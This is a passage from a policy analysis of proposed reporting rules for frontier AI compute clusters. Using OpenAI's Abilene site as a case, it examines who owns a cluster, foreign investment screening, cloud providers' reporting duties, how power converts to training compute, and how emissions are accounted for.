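If a reporting form for Abilene had a single box for "owner", Lancium would be a correct answer for the land, the property company for the buildings and Oracle for the chips. OpenAI decided to train the model but owns none of these, so it would not be a correct answer. Two officials could receive different names for the same site and wrongly conclude that there were two sites or that someone had lied.

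The 2023 executive order would have avoided part of this problem, because Oracle would probably have reported the hardware and OpenAI would have reported its training activities. But the Commerce Department would have needed a way to match the two reports, such as a shared site number or a requirement that each company name the other.

A single answer can also go out of date. Crusoe planned to own the data centre, but the joint venture took over less than a year later. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took two further buildings next to the existing eight (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*). Neighbouring buildings will then hold chips for two competing developers, although Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI. A form therefore needs to link each name to particular buildings and dates.

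Belfield argues that companies already hold all the information he wants them to share, but for ownership this is only partly true. OpenAI knows that it rents from Oracle and knows who built the site. It may well not know who has invested in Blue Owl's funds, because it has no contract with those investors. A government that wants their names would do better to ask Blue Owl.

### Does ownership show who is accountable?

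Belfield includes ownership because it would make clear which company is responsible for the training and "best placed to answer any further questions". At Abilene, Oracle owns the cluster. It supplied the machines but did not decide what to train, how to test the model or whether to release it. OpenAI is responsible for those decisions, and a government would already know that because, under Belfield's proposal, the developer files the report.

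The entry is still useful because it gives the government the name of a second company with its own records. If OpenAI declared that it had used 50,000 chips for two months, officials could ask Oracle whether its invoices matched. They could not do this with a developer that owns its cluster, since the same company would keep both sets of records.

The usefulness of this check depends on which owner the government contacts. A property company may have no staff of its own, and its managers may do little more than collect rent and pay lenders. If an official found the company in county land records and asked it about a training run, it could truthfully say it knew nothing.

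Legal owners may also have little power to intervene. OpenAI could stop a training run and save the partly trained model. Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access to the machines. The owners of the buildings have leased them out for 15 years and probably have no right to interfere with the computers while the tenant keeps to the lease. In an emergency, a government would need to reach the developer and the operator, preferably through named people with the authority to act at night or over a weekend.

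The training of OpenAI's Astra shows that companies other than the developer can know details of a run. Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors on a September 2026 earnings call that OpenAI had trained the model at Abilene, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had written online that the run used about 100,000 Nvidia chips. Both men made their remarks after the model's release, so the remarks don't prove that either company knew about the run before it began.

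*GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a conference in March that the company was then using Abilene to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world. Officials who followed the news could therefore have connected the developer, the site and the chip owner about six months before the release. But Abilene is unusually well publicised. President Trump announced Stargate, and OpenAI and Oracle have taken journalists and politicians around the site. A developer that wanted to keep a training run secret could rent chips through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name.

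For that reason a form should also ask for each company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. American officials can't rely on a national register to find it. A law passed in 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

### Foreign owners and investors

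A government may also want to know whether a foreign state could use a stake in a cluster to gain access to it or influence over it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, examines this risk for the American government. It can review deals that give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review some smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. CFIUS can attach conditions to a deal, and the president can block or reverse it.

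Investors must notify CFIUS of certain deals, but for many others notification is voluntary. In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency company whose majority owners were Chinese nationals, to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. MineOne had bought the land two years earlier and installed computers there without notifying CFIUS, which learned of the site from a member of the public. The site was a cryptocurrency mine, but such mines can be hard to tell apart from AI clusters from outside, and the Abilene cluster was first planned as one. A register of large computing sites and their ultimate owners could have alerted CFIUS sooner, if MineOne had reported truthfully.

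Stargate involves foreign money at several levels. *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development* (Wilson, 2025) lists the Japanese company SoftBank and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, among the programme's backers. The US investment banking arm of the Spanish group Santander, or an affiliate, arranged Lancium's $600 million loan.

None of this implies that a foreign government controls the Abilene cluster. An investor in a programme does not necessarily own part of each site, and a lender normally has no say in how a borrower's tenants use their computers. CFIUS rules reflect this. An ordinary loan from a foreign bank is not by itself a deal that the committee can review, though it may become one if the borrower is about to default and the bank could take control. The committee also usually cannot review investments made through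 a fund by investors who have no vote and no access to technical information.

To assess foreign influence, officials need to know what rights an investor has as well as the size of its stake. A fund with 30 per cent of a property company may only receive rent, while an investor with 5 per cent of a developer and a seat on its board may see plans for the next model. Part of the United Kingdom's system uses a simpler test. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, investors must notify the government before they acquire more than 25 per cent of certain companies in 17 sensitive fields, which include AI and data infrastructure. This threshold is easy to apply, but it would not by itself require the investor on the developer's board to notify the government.

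Another limit of investment screening is that it applies only to buyers. A foreign company that rents 10,000 chips for three months acquires no land, shares or hardware, yet it uses the cluster far more than a passive investor in the building does. Governments have to learn about such customers in other ways, and the cloud provider is the company most likely to know who they are.

### Cloud providers as informants

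*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies supplying computing power take on a role comparable to that of banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones. Governments now depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and the paper argues that cloud providers could help to check those reports.

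Providers already hold much of the necessary information, including whom they bill and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably use these data to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computing it had consumed. A provider can also calculate the most computing a customer could have done without looking at the customer's code or data. If its records show that a customer had 50,000 H100s for 60 days, the customer cannot have performed more than about 2.6 × 10^26 operations on them at 16-bit precision, or about twice that at 8-bit precision, which developers also use for some training.

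Without access to the customer's code and data, however, the provider could not confirm what data the customer used for training or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets. Providers would therefore be better at checking the size of a declared run than its safety.

The 2023 executive order's clause on cloud providers covered only foreign customers, so Oracle would not have had to report OpenAI. Heim and colleagues recommend adding domestic customers who use as much computing power as frontier training requires. They also focus on the companies that own and operate data centres rather than individual buildings. This would help when a developer splits a training run across several campuses, since one provider could add up the customer's use across all of them.

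If the developer rents from several providers, each would see only part of the run. For example, four providers splitting a run of 10^26 operations equally would each see 2.5 × 10^25, well below the order's threshold. To detect the run, a government would have to collect reports on smaller amounts of computing and add together those with the same ultimate customer. These reports would cover more companies that are not training frontier models.

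A provider may also be reluctant to report a customer it depends on. In September 2026, Oracle had $664 billion in contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, and its deal with OpenAI was worth $300 billion at signing. Legal penalties for false or missing reports would give Oracle a reason to be accurate, but officials should not assume it is impartial.

Developers that own their clusters pose a harder problem. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing power to its own AI researchers, so that it can't avoid them by calling the work internal. Google's data centre division, for example, would have to keep records about Google's model developers. The records might be useful to an inspector, but they would not be independent evidence, because the same company would control both the hardware and the records of its use.

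## Total power: computing capacity, electrical demand and what one reveals about the other

Belfield's list includes a cluster's total computing power, but most public figures for large data centres are in megawatts. Pilz and Heim used megawatts in their survey of the industry because companies hardly ever publish how fast their hardware is. A government that knows one of these quantities can estimate the other if it also knows which chips the site has and exactly what the megawatts measure.

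### What a figure in megawatts may mean

IT power is the most that a site's servers, storage and network switches can draw. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and the electricity lost in converting grid voltage to the low voltage that chips need. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is usually 20 to 50 per cent higher than IT power. It gives Colossus 2 an IT power of 946 MW, which would put the site's facility power at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 GW.

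*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, measured at the plug. Companies normally report an annual average, such as Google's 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. To estimate capacity, Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead uses a "peak PUE", the maximum facility power divided by the maximum IT power. It assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence. Peak PUE is a little higher than the average because cooling systems work hardest on hot summer days.

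PUE measures only overheads, so a data centre full of outdated chips can have an excellent PUE and still do little computing per megawatt.

Contracted grid capacity is the most power that a site may draw from the grid. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) point out that data centres add design margins to their expected needs when they request capacity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models the request by adding up the maximum power of every server, multiplying by a PUE near the top of the site's range, and adding 5 per cent in case components fail.

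Average draw is lower than any of these maximums, because some equipment is always idle or under repair. Epoch AI puts it at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. It also depends on the kind of work. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80 per cent of their computing capability, that inference servers will run at 20 per cent in 2030, and that an idle AI server draws a fifth of its rated power. If power rises in proportion to use between idle and full speed, 100 MW of servers would draw an average of 84 MW in training and 36 MW in inference.

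The table applies these measures to the Abilene site. Some values are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates, and none is a meter reading.

| Measure | Abilene | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power | 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 2.0 × 10^21 at 8-bit | Hardware equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s |
| IT power | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Facility power | About 1,180 MW | Eight buildings at 147 MW each |
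| Peak PUE | 1.43 | Facility power divided by IT power |
| Grid capacity with a 5 per cent margin | About 1,240 MW | What the operator might request if all its power came from the grid |
| Average draw | 710 to 940 MW | 60 to 80 per cent of facility power |

The electrical figures all describe the same buildings, but the highest is about 1.7 times the lowest. The grid contract may be smaller than the table suggests, since Abilene also has gas turbines. The figure of 147 MW per building is itself a judgement, which Epoch AI made after comparing six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW.

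Experts also use "power capacity" for different measures. In the glossary by Smith and colleagues it means the supply to servers and other computing equipment, but Pilz and Heim use it for the whole facility. Abilene's computing equipment can draw 824 MW. An official who mistook that figure for facility power would divide it by the PUE and get 576 MW for the computing equipment, which is 30 per cent too low. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) multiplies by PUE only where its source gives IT power, which avoids the opposite mistake of treating facility power as IT power. A reporting form could prevent both mistakes by asking for IT power and facility power separately.

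### From chips to megawatts and back

To convert a chip count into megawatts, an official has to add the power of everything that supports the chips. Nvidia sells the 700-watt H100 in a server that holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and fans. Pilz and Heim give the server's rated power as 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Estimation* reaches the same result by multiplying the chip's rating by 1.82.

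A cluster at the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have about 100,000 H100s. Their servers have a combined rating of about 130 MW, and a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 raises the total to between 150 and 180 MW.

The servers may never draw their full rated power. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a maximum of 8.5 kW, a sixth below the rating, based on measurements of the same type of server during training. With that figure, the threshold cluster needs about 106 MW before cooling. Since facility power is a multiple of IT power, any error in the server estimate carries through to the site estimate.

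xAI's first Colossus site offers a rough check. According to Pilz and colleagues, in March 2025 it had 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, and needed about 300 MW. At 1.3 kW each, the chips and their servers account for about 255 MW, so the published figure implies a PUE of just under 1.2. That is plausible, but the check is weak. Pilz and colleagues call the 300 MW an estimate, and when they had no reported figure they calculated power from the number and type of chips. The two calculations may therefore agree because they use the same inputs.

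The reverse conversion, from megawatts to chips, is easier to get wrong. In 2023, Pilz and Heim divided 20 MW by the power of a server and calculated that a 20 MW data centre could hold about 16,000 H100s. They called this a simplified estimate. It leaves no power for cooling, and with a PUE of 1.4 the same data centre could hold only about 11,000.

Not knowing which chips a data centre contains is a bigger source of error. Epoch AI now lists the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by IT power, at 1,037 MW. But Colossus 2 has 36 per cent more computing power despite its lower IT power, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s against New Carlisle's 820,000.

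The ratio of computing power to electrical power also changes at a single site as the owner replaces its hardware. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s on 237 MW of IT power. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have the equivalent of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW, which is about four and a half times the computing power on two-thirds more electrical power.

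Pilz and colleagues found that operations per watt in the leading AI supercomputers grew by 34% a year between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. They projected that if trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have ten times as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, 30 times its electrical power and 100 times its computing capacity. As efficiency rises, a reporting threshold set in megawatts would exempt more computing each year unless officials kept lowering it.

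### Which operations count?

A threshold in operations per second has a different weakness, because chips work faster when they represent each number with fewer bits, at some cost in precision. An H100, for instance, is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

The draft rule in the Federal Register counted both integer and floating-point operations towards a cluster's theoretical maximum, but it did not name a number format. A company with 60,000 H100s would have had 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision and 1.2 × 10^20 at 8-bit. The company could have argued that it was below the threshold, and an official could have disagreed.

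The official would probably have had the stronger argument, because the rule referred to a theoretical maximum and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Asking for the number and model of the chips would be the easiest way to settle the matter, since anyone can look up a chip's speed in each format.

### How much training could a one-gigawatt site do?

Suppose a site has a facility power of 1 GW and a peak PUE of 1.4. That leaves about 714 MW for computing equipment, enough for 560,000 H100s in their servers. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform

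560,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

at 16-bit precision. The 0.4 is utilisation, the share of the chips' rated speed that the developer achieves in practice. Pilz and colleagues use the same 40 per cent for large training runs. It is lower than the 80 per cent that Smith and colleagues assume for training servers, but they use their figure to estimate electricity. A chip that is waiting for data can draw a good deal of power while it performs few operations.

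The same calculation works for Nvidia's B200, the chip in many of the largest sites built since 2025. In Nvidia's GB200 servers, each B200 is rated at up to 1,200 watts and performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 5 × 10^15 at 8-bit. Epoch AI estimates that total server power in these systems is 1.53 times the chips' own power, that switches and other computing equipment add 14 per cent, and that the whole facility needs 1.4 times the result. Together, these overheads multiply the chip's power by 2.44, so each chip requires about 2.9 kW of site power, of which the chip itself uses about two-fifths. A 1 GW site could hold about 340,000 B200s.

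The next table gives the training compute available in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, in units of 10^27 FLOP. The last row assumes the ratio of computing to electrical power that Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in 2028.

| Hardware in a 1 GW site | Whole site, 16-bit | Whole site, 8-bit | Quarter of site, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560,000 H100s | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 340,000 B200s | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
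| Google's chips at Omaha, 2028 projection | 5.0 | 10.1 | 2.5 |

The highest estimate is about 12 times the lowest in the table, and more than 20 times what a quarter of the H100 site could do at 16-bit precision. Lowering the PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 would raise each figure by only a sixth.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the government wants to know. Even a quarter of the H100 site at 16-bit precision would supply four times the order's model threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An official who knew only that a site full of AI chips had 1 GW of power could therefore be confident that it could do a reportable training run, but could not work out how large the run would be.

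The same arithmetic works reasonably well for an older model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips using about 30 MW, for 95 days at 33 per cent utilisation. If these were Nvidia A100s, rated at 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second, the run used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the usual outside estimate. In the same time and at the same utilisation, a 30 MW site with B200s could now perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 8-bit precision. That run would exceed the order's threshold for a model, even though the cluster would be at only half the order's threshold for hardware.

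### From computing power to capability

Belfield expects that disclosing a cluster's computing power would improve forecasts of what AI models will be able to do. Pilz and Heim likewise suggest that data centres offer a way to estimate and monitor developers' capabilities. Both ideas depend on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's training compute to its performance.

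Performance here usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that if a developer balanced the model's size and its training data well, the loss L fell with training compute C roughly as

L = A × C^(−0.05),

where A is a constant. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. The formula held across a very wide range of model sizes, so a developer could train several small models and predict the loss of a much larger one.

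A government that wanted to use such a formula to forecast capability from a site's power would have to make four assumptions:

- it knows the site's chips well enough to convert electrical power into computing power;
- it knows how much of that computing power will go into one training run, and for how long;
- the developer's methods resemble those behind the formula;
- a given loss corresponds to particular abilities, such as writing software that can break into computers.

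Converting to computing power is the easiest part, if companies report their chips. The share of a site's computing power that goes into one training run is much less certain. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned AI supercomputers consistently had about ten times the computing power that the largest training runs needed. Their comparison leaves out the experiments developers run before the final training run. IFP judges that splitting compute roughly evenly between training and inference is most efficient for the industry, but it considers the actual split highly uncertain.

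The Abilene site, a recent example, now has computing power equivalent to about 400,000 B200s. If the roughly 100,000 chips that OpenAI used there to train Astra were of that generation, the run used about a quarter of the site's present capacity, and an official who assumed it used the whole site would have overestimated its size fourfold. Some of the present capacity was probably still under construction when the run began.

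Training time and chip utilisation can also matter more than cluster size. According to IFP, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but its cluster was only about six times as fast. OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and kept the chips busier, so someone watching only the hardware would have missed most of the increase.

Longer runs and better utilisation can only partly make up for a slower cluster. Utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent, and IFP calculates that if a run would take longer than about 14 months, the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and software. It concludes that longer runs and better utilisation could reduce the need for faster clusters by a factor of 11 at most. A cluster's computing power therefore still limits training compute, and a developer with only 30 MW could not carry out a run of 10^28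 FLOP with today's chips in any reasonable time.

### Better methods and longer thinking

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, so an upper bound on operations does not set an upper bound on capability. IFP estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls to a third each year, and so to a ninth after two years. At that rate, a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to one of 9 × 10^27 FLOP using 2024 methods, and a formula calibrated on 2024 models would underestimate its capability. The rate is uncertain. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts efficiency gains at about 400 per cent a year.

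IFP argues that better algorithms do not make hardware less valuable, because a company with more chips can apply the same improvements at a larger scale. This is a good reason to expect that the largest clusters will usually produce the most capable models at any given time. But it does not help predict what those models can do, or how capable a smaller developer might become two years later.

Since 2024, developers have also devoted more compute to reinforcement learning. Researchers fitted the formula for loss to models that learned to predict text, and it does not describe learning from rewarded answers. OpenAI's o1, which brought the approach to wide public attention, was much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models, and IFP took this as a sign that developers could improve reasoning without more training data. Such models also do better when given more time to answer.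 Their capability therefore depends partly on inference, which happens after training and may happen at a different site.

Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. GPT-4 used seventy times as much compute as GPT-3, which reduces the loss by only about 19 per cent in OpenAI's 2020 formula. Nobody could have predicted from that percentage that GPT-4 would pass professional examinations that GPT-3 failed. Uncertainty in a government's estimate of compute may therefore be a smaller problem than it seems, because a tenfold error would change the predicted loss by only 11 per cent, and even the correct loss would leave the government unsure what the model could do.

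Forecasts of hardware have a better record than forecasts of what models can do. In late 2024, IFP used the growth of training compute to project that models released in 2026 could need 100,000 chips or more, and Astra used about that many. Reports on clusters would probably improve such forecasts, which are useful for planning electricity supply and deciding how many auditors to hire. A government would have to test a model to find out whether it can help someone build a weapon.

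### Should compute decide who answers to the government?

Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks rules based on computing hardware are unsuitable as a general way to govern AI inside the United States. He accepts that officials can track chips more easily than software. But he argues that governments have so far used controls on computing mainly to deny it to foreign rivals, and that denying it to the domestic economy would be senseless. He also opposes chips that monitor their own use because, in his view, the government would be making every company install a security weakness.

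Ball's objections to thresholds for models are more relevant to reporting. The frontier moves so fast that a fixed threshold soon covers ordinary models and small companies. Models also change almost weekly, so it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins. He points out that many thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, even though they were plainly among the most advanced. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier, including their security and internal research, than particular models.

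Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to trigger closer questions. Under the 2024 draft rule, the operation count determined who had to answer BIS's questions, and the answers would have informed any judgement about risk. A trigger also has to work before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute is one of the few relevant quantities that a developer has already planned by then and that an outsider can check.

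This reply answers the objection that compute is a crude measure of danger, but not the objection about reasoning models, because nobody asks questions about a model that never reaches the threshold. The draft rule counted reinforcement learning as training but did not specify whether a company had to add successive stages together. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP to teach a model to predict text and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the 10^26 threshold if the stages counted as one run, but not if they counted as two.

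A threshold for clusters avoids this problem because it depends on the hardware, not on how a developer divides its work. It also comes closer to Ball's preference for regulating companies, since an owner would have to report regardless of which models it trained. But it also covers cloud companies that develop no models of their own, and it can miss developers that rent from several providers.

Ball's concern about small companies is less pressing for clusters. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At 16-bit precision, a cluster at the order's threshold would cost about $4.8 billion with H100s and $3.2 billion with B200s. If Google's chips improve as Epoch AI projects for Omaha, the cost would be about $1.7 billion in 2028. No small company can afford that, but more companies will be able to over time. BIS planned to revise its thresholds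 as technology advanced.

Ball himself supports a rule at the level of the data centre, which would give large clusters faster federal permits if their owners meet strict cybersecurity standards. To apply it, officials would need to know how much computing power a planned site will have, but would not need to predict any model's capability.

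## Primary energy source: physical supply, contracts and emissions

Belfield gives "nuclear, gas, etc." as examples of the primary energy source a developer might report for a cluster. One word is enough for a site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines. But most data centres buy electricity from a grid fed by many power stations, and some data centre owners also pay for wind or solar power elsewhere. A company could truthfully give several answers for the same cluster, and they would imply very different emissions.

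### Four answers to "what powers this site?"

An engineer would identify a data centre's primary energy source by looking for a power plant on or beside the site. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by Cleanview, a research firm that tracks power and data centre projects, describes one such site in Virginia. Vantage Data Centers has run it on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility would not be able to connect it to the grid for many years. Gas is the site's only source for now, but that will change if Vantage connects it to the grid, as it eventually plans to do.

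A data centre that already has a grid connection physically draws on the grid's mix of energy sources. Nobody can trace electricity from one power station to one customer, so analysts assign every customer the average mix. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 2,132 American data centres. It matches each one to its balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in a region, and assumes that every power plant there supplied it in proportion to the plant's annual output. On this basis, fossil fuels generated about 56 per cent of the data centres' electricity, renewables 22 per cent and nuclear power 21 per cent.

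A company asked about a data centre's energy source may prefer to cite its contracts. In a power purchase agreement, the company commits to buy a power plant's output for many years, which helps the developer borrow money to build the plant. The buyer usually also receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour, which entitles it to claim that electricity as its own. The plant may be hundreds of kilometres from the data centre. Large technology companies signed 43 per cent of the world's clean power purchase agreements in 2024, according to *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026).

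Contracts normally match a company's use with clean supply over a whole year. A stricter method compares them hour by hour. Suppose a cluster draws a constant 300 MW, or 7,200 MWh a day, and its owner buys 7,200 MWh a day from a solar farm that generates evenly for ten hours. The owner can claim that solar power covers all the cluster's use. During those ten hours, however, the cluster uses only 3,000 MWh of the farm's output, so the hourly match is 42 per cent. Other customers use the rest, and other power stations supply the cluster for the remaining 14 hours.

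The word "primary" needs a definition, since a site may draw half its power from on-site turbines and half from the grid. A form could avoid the need for one by asking for the megawatt-hours from on-site plants, listed by fuel, and the megawatt-hours from the grid, with the grid named. Contracts would go in a separate box, because they describe the power the company paid for, which may not be the power that reached the building.

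### The emissions of a 90-day run

A cluster that draws 300 MW for 90 days uses 300 × 24 × 90 = 648,000 MWh. Its emissions equal this figure multiplied by the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour.

A gas plant's emissions per megawatt-hour depend on how efficiently it burns its fuel. Burning natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Energy Information Administration reports that American combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, use about 7.6 million Btu per megawatt-hour. Simple turbines waste that heat and use about 11 million. Combined-cycle plants therefore emit roughly 400 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and simple turbines roughly 580 kg.

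| Supply | CO2 per MWh | Emissions over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, at the plant | 0 kg | 0 tonnes |
| Nuclear, including construction and fuel | 12 kg | 7,800 tonnes |
| French grid | 58 kg | 38,000 tonnes |
| PJM grid, recalculated from its fuel mix | about 360 kg | 233,000 tonnes |
| Efficient gas plant | 400 kg | 259,000 tonnes |
| PJM grid, Guidi and colleagues' figure | 576 kg | 373,000 tonnes |
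| Simple on-site turbines | 580 kg | 376,000 tonnes |

The higher nuclear figure is the median in the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The grid figures of 58 and 576 kg come from Guidi and colleagues.

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania and all or part of 11 other states, appears twice because its published figure of 576 kg per megawatt-hour looks too high. Guidi and colleagues report that coal supplied 19 per cent of the electricity there, nuclear power 32 per cent and renewables 7 per cent. If coal emits about 1,000 kg per megawatt-hour and efficient gas plants supplied the rest of the electricity, the average is about 360 kg. Less efficient gas plants would raise it somewhat, but not to 576 kg. The same doubt affects Guidi and colleagues' best-known finding, that electricity for American data centres was 48 per cent more carbon-intensive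 than the national average, because they took the national average from another source that may have used a different method.

The choice of figure affects comparisons between companies. A cluster powered by simple turbines emits almost exactly as much as one on PJM's grid if the published figure is used, but 60 per cent more if the recalculated figure is used.

Two other estimates are a little lower than the figure for simple turbines but support it. xAI plans to install 41 permanent turbines near Memphis, and its permit application put their potential emissions at more than 6 million US tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If these turbines make up the company's planned 1.2 GW plant and run at full output all year, they will emit about 520 kg per megawatt-hour. *Understanding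 the dynamics of the environmental impacts of AI* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 310,000 MWh, roughly half the electricity of the example, and emitted 154,000 tonnes from gas turbines, or about 500 kg per megawatt-hour.

The example assumes that 300 MW is the site's average draw. Hugging Face's *Power, Heat, and Intelligence* puts the draw during training at 80 per cent of capacity, so if 300 MW is the maximum, every figure in the table falls by a fifth. The gas rows include only emissions from the plant's chimney. The IPCC's median for combined-cycle gas, which includes methane leaks and construction, is 490 kg per MWh. The example also omits chip manufacture, the experiments before the training run and all later use of the model.

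A larger omission is how the rest of the electricity system responds. Existing nuclear reactors, wind farms and solar farms already run whenever they can, so when a new cluster adds 300 MW of demand, gas or coal plants usually supply the increase. If the cluster buys the output of an existing reactor, the table lists its emissions as zero, but the reactor's former customers need another supply. If efficient gas plants provide it, total emissions rise by 259,000 tonnes. A member of a UK Parliament committee raised the same objection about renewables with an industry witness, arguing that wind and solar farms built to serve data centres no longer replace fossil fuels. Buying from a new plant avoids this problem if nobody would have built the plant otherwise. Microsoft's agreement to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania more plausibly meets that condition than a purchase from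 an operating reactor.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies calculate emissions under the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate carbon accounting. It requires two totals for purchased electricity, one location-based and one market-based. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains that the location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company operates, and the market-based method uses the emissions of the electricity the company has chosen to buy.

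Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how far location-based and market-based emissions totals can diverge. At first the plant supplied the campus directly, so both methods used the reactor's own emissions and gave totals close to zero. In June 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, announced that the campus would switch to a grid connection in 2026 while Amazon went on buying the reactor's output. After the switch, the location-based method has to use the average emissions rate of the PJM grid. If the campus drew 300 MW for 90 days, its location-based emissions would be between 233,000 and 373,000 tonnes, and its market-based emissions would still be zero.

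Neither method covers gas that a company burns in its own turbines. The protocol counts those emissions as direct (Scope 1) and emissions from purchased electricity as Scope 2, and wind or solar certificates can reduce only the Scope 2 figure. Emissions from a supplier's operations fall under Scope 3. OpenAI rents its computers at Abilene from Oracle, so emissions from the electricity they use belong in OpenAI's Scope 3 total. A developer in that position could publish its full Scope 1 and 2 emissions without including any from its training runs.

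The protocol's managers have proposed stricter market-based rules. Large organisations would have to match certificates with their electricity use hour by hour, and the clean power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly supply them. Linklaters' *GHG Protocol consults on changes to Scope 2 emissions reporting* points out that certificates could become scarce at night and at other times when renewable output is low.

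The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and only 22 per cent of commenters strongly favoured hourly matching, according to Trellis' *Update GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*. Opponents argued that the market-based method is meant to record purchases, which need no physical link to a company's consumption, and that the extra cost would drive voluntary buyers away. Supporters replied that annual matching lets companies claim electricity they could not have used, and that stricter rules would direct money to new plants that generate when grids lack clean power. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of the responses, so the result partly reflects the views of those who would have to comply, but campaign groups and academics were also divided. In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several market-based approaches.

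A government that wants comparable figures would therefore do better to collect megawatt-hours and apply one set of emission factors to every company than to ask for "emissions under the GHG Protocol". Location-based totals are more comparable than market-based ones, but respondents to the consultation warned that two companies on the same grid could still use different emission factors.

### Would comparison push emissions down?

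Belfield writes that if the public could compare companies' power sources, "this could encourage a race to the top on reducing emissions". He offers no evidence, but research on other disclosure rules gives the idea some support. Since 2013 the United Kingdom has required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Downar and colleagues (2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and found that the rule reduced emissions by about 8 per cent. They used verified data from the European carbon market, so the companies could not have produced the fall by describing themselves differently.

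Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied an American programme that publishes the emissions of individual large plants. Power stations in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent. But companies that owned both covered and exempt power stations shifted some of their emissions to the exempt ones. Similarly, if a rule covered only frontier training runs, a developer could use its cleanest site for those runs and its gas turbines for everything else.

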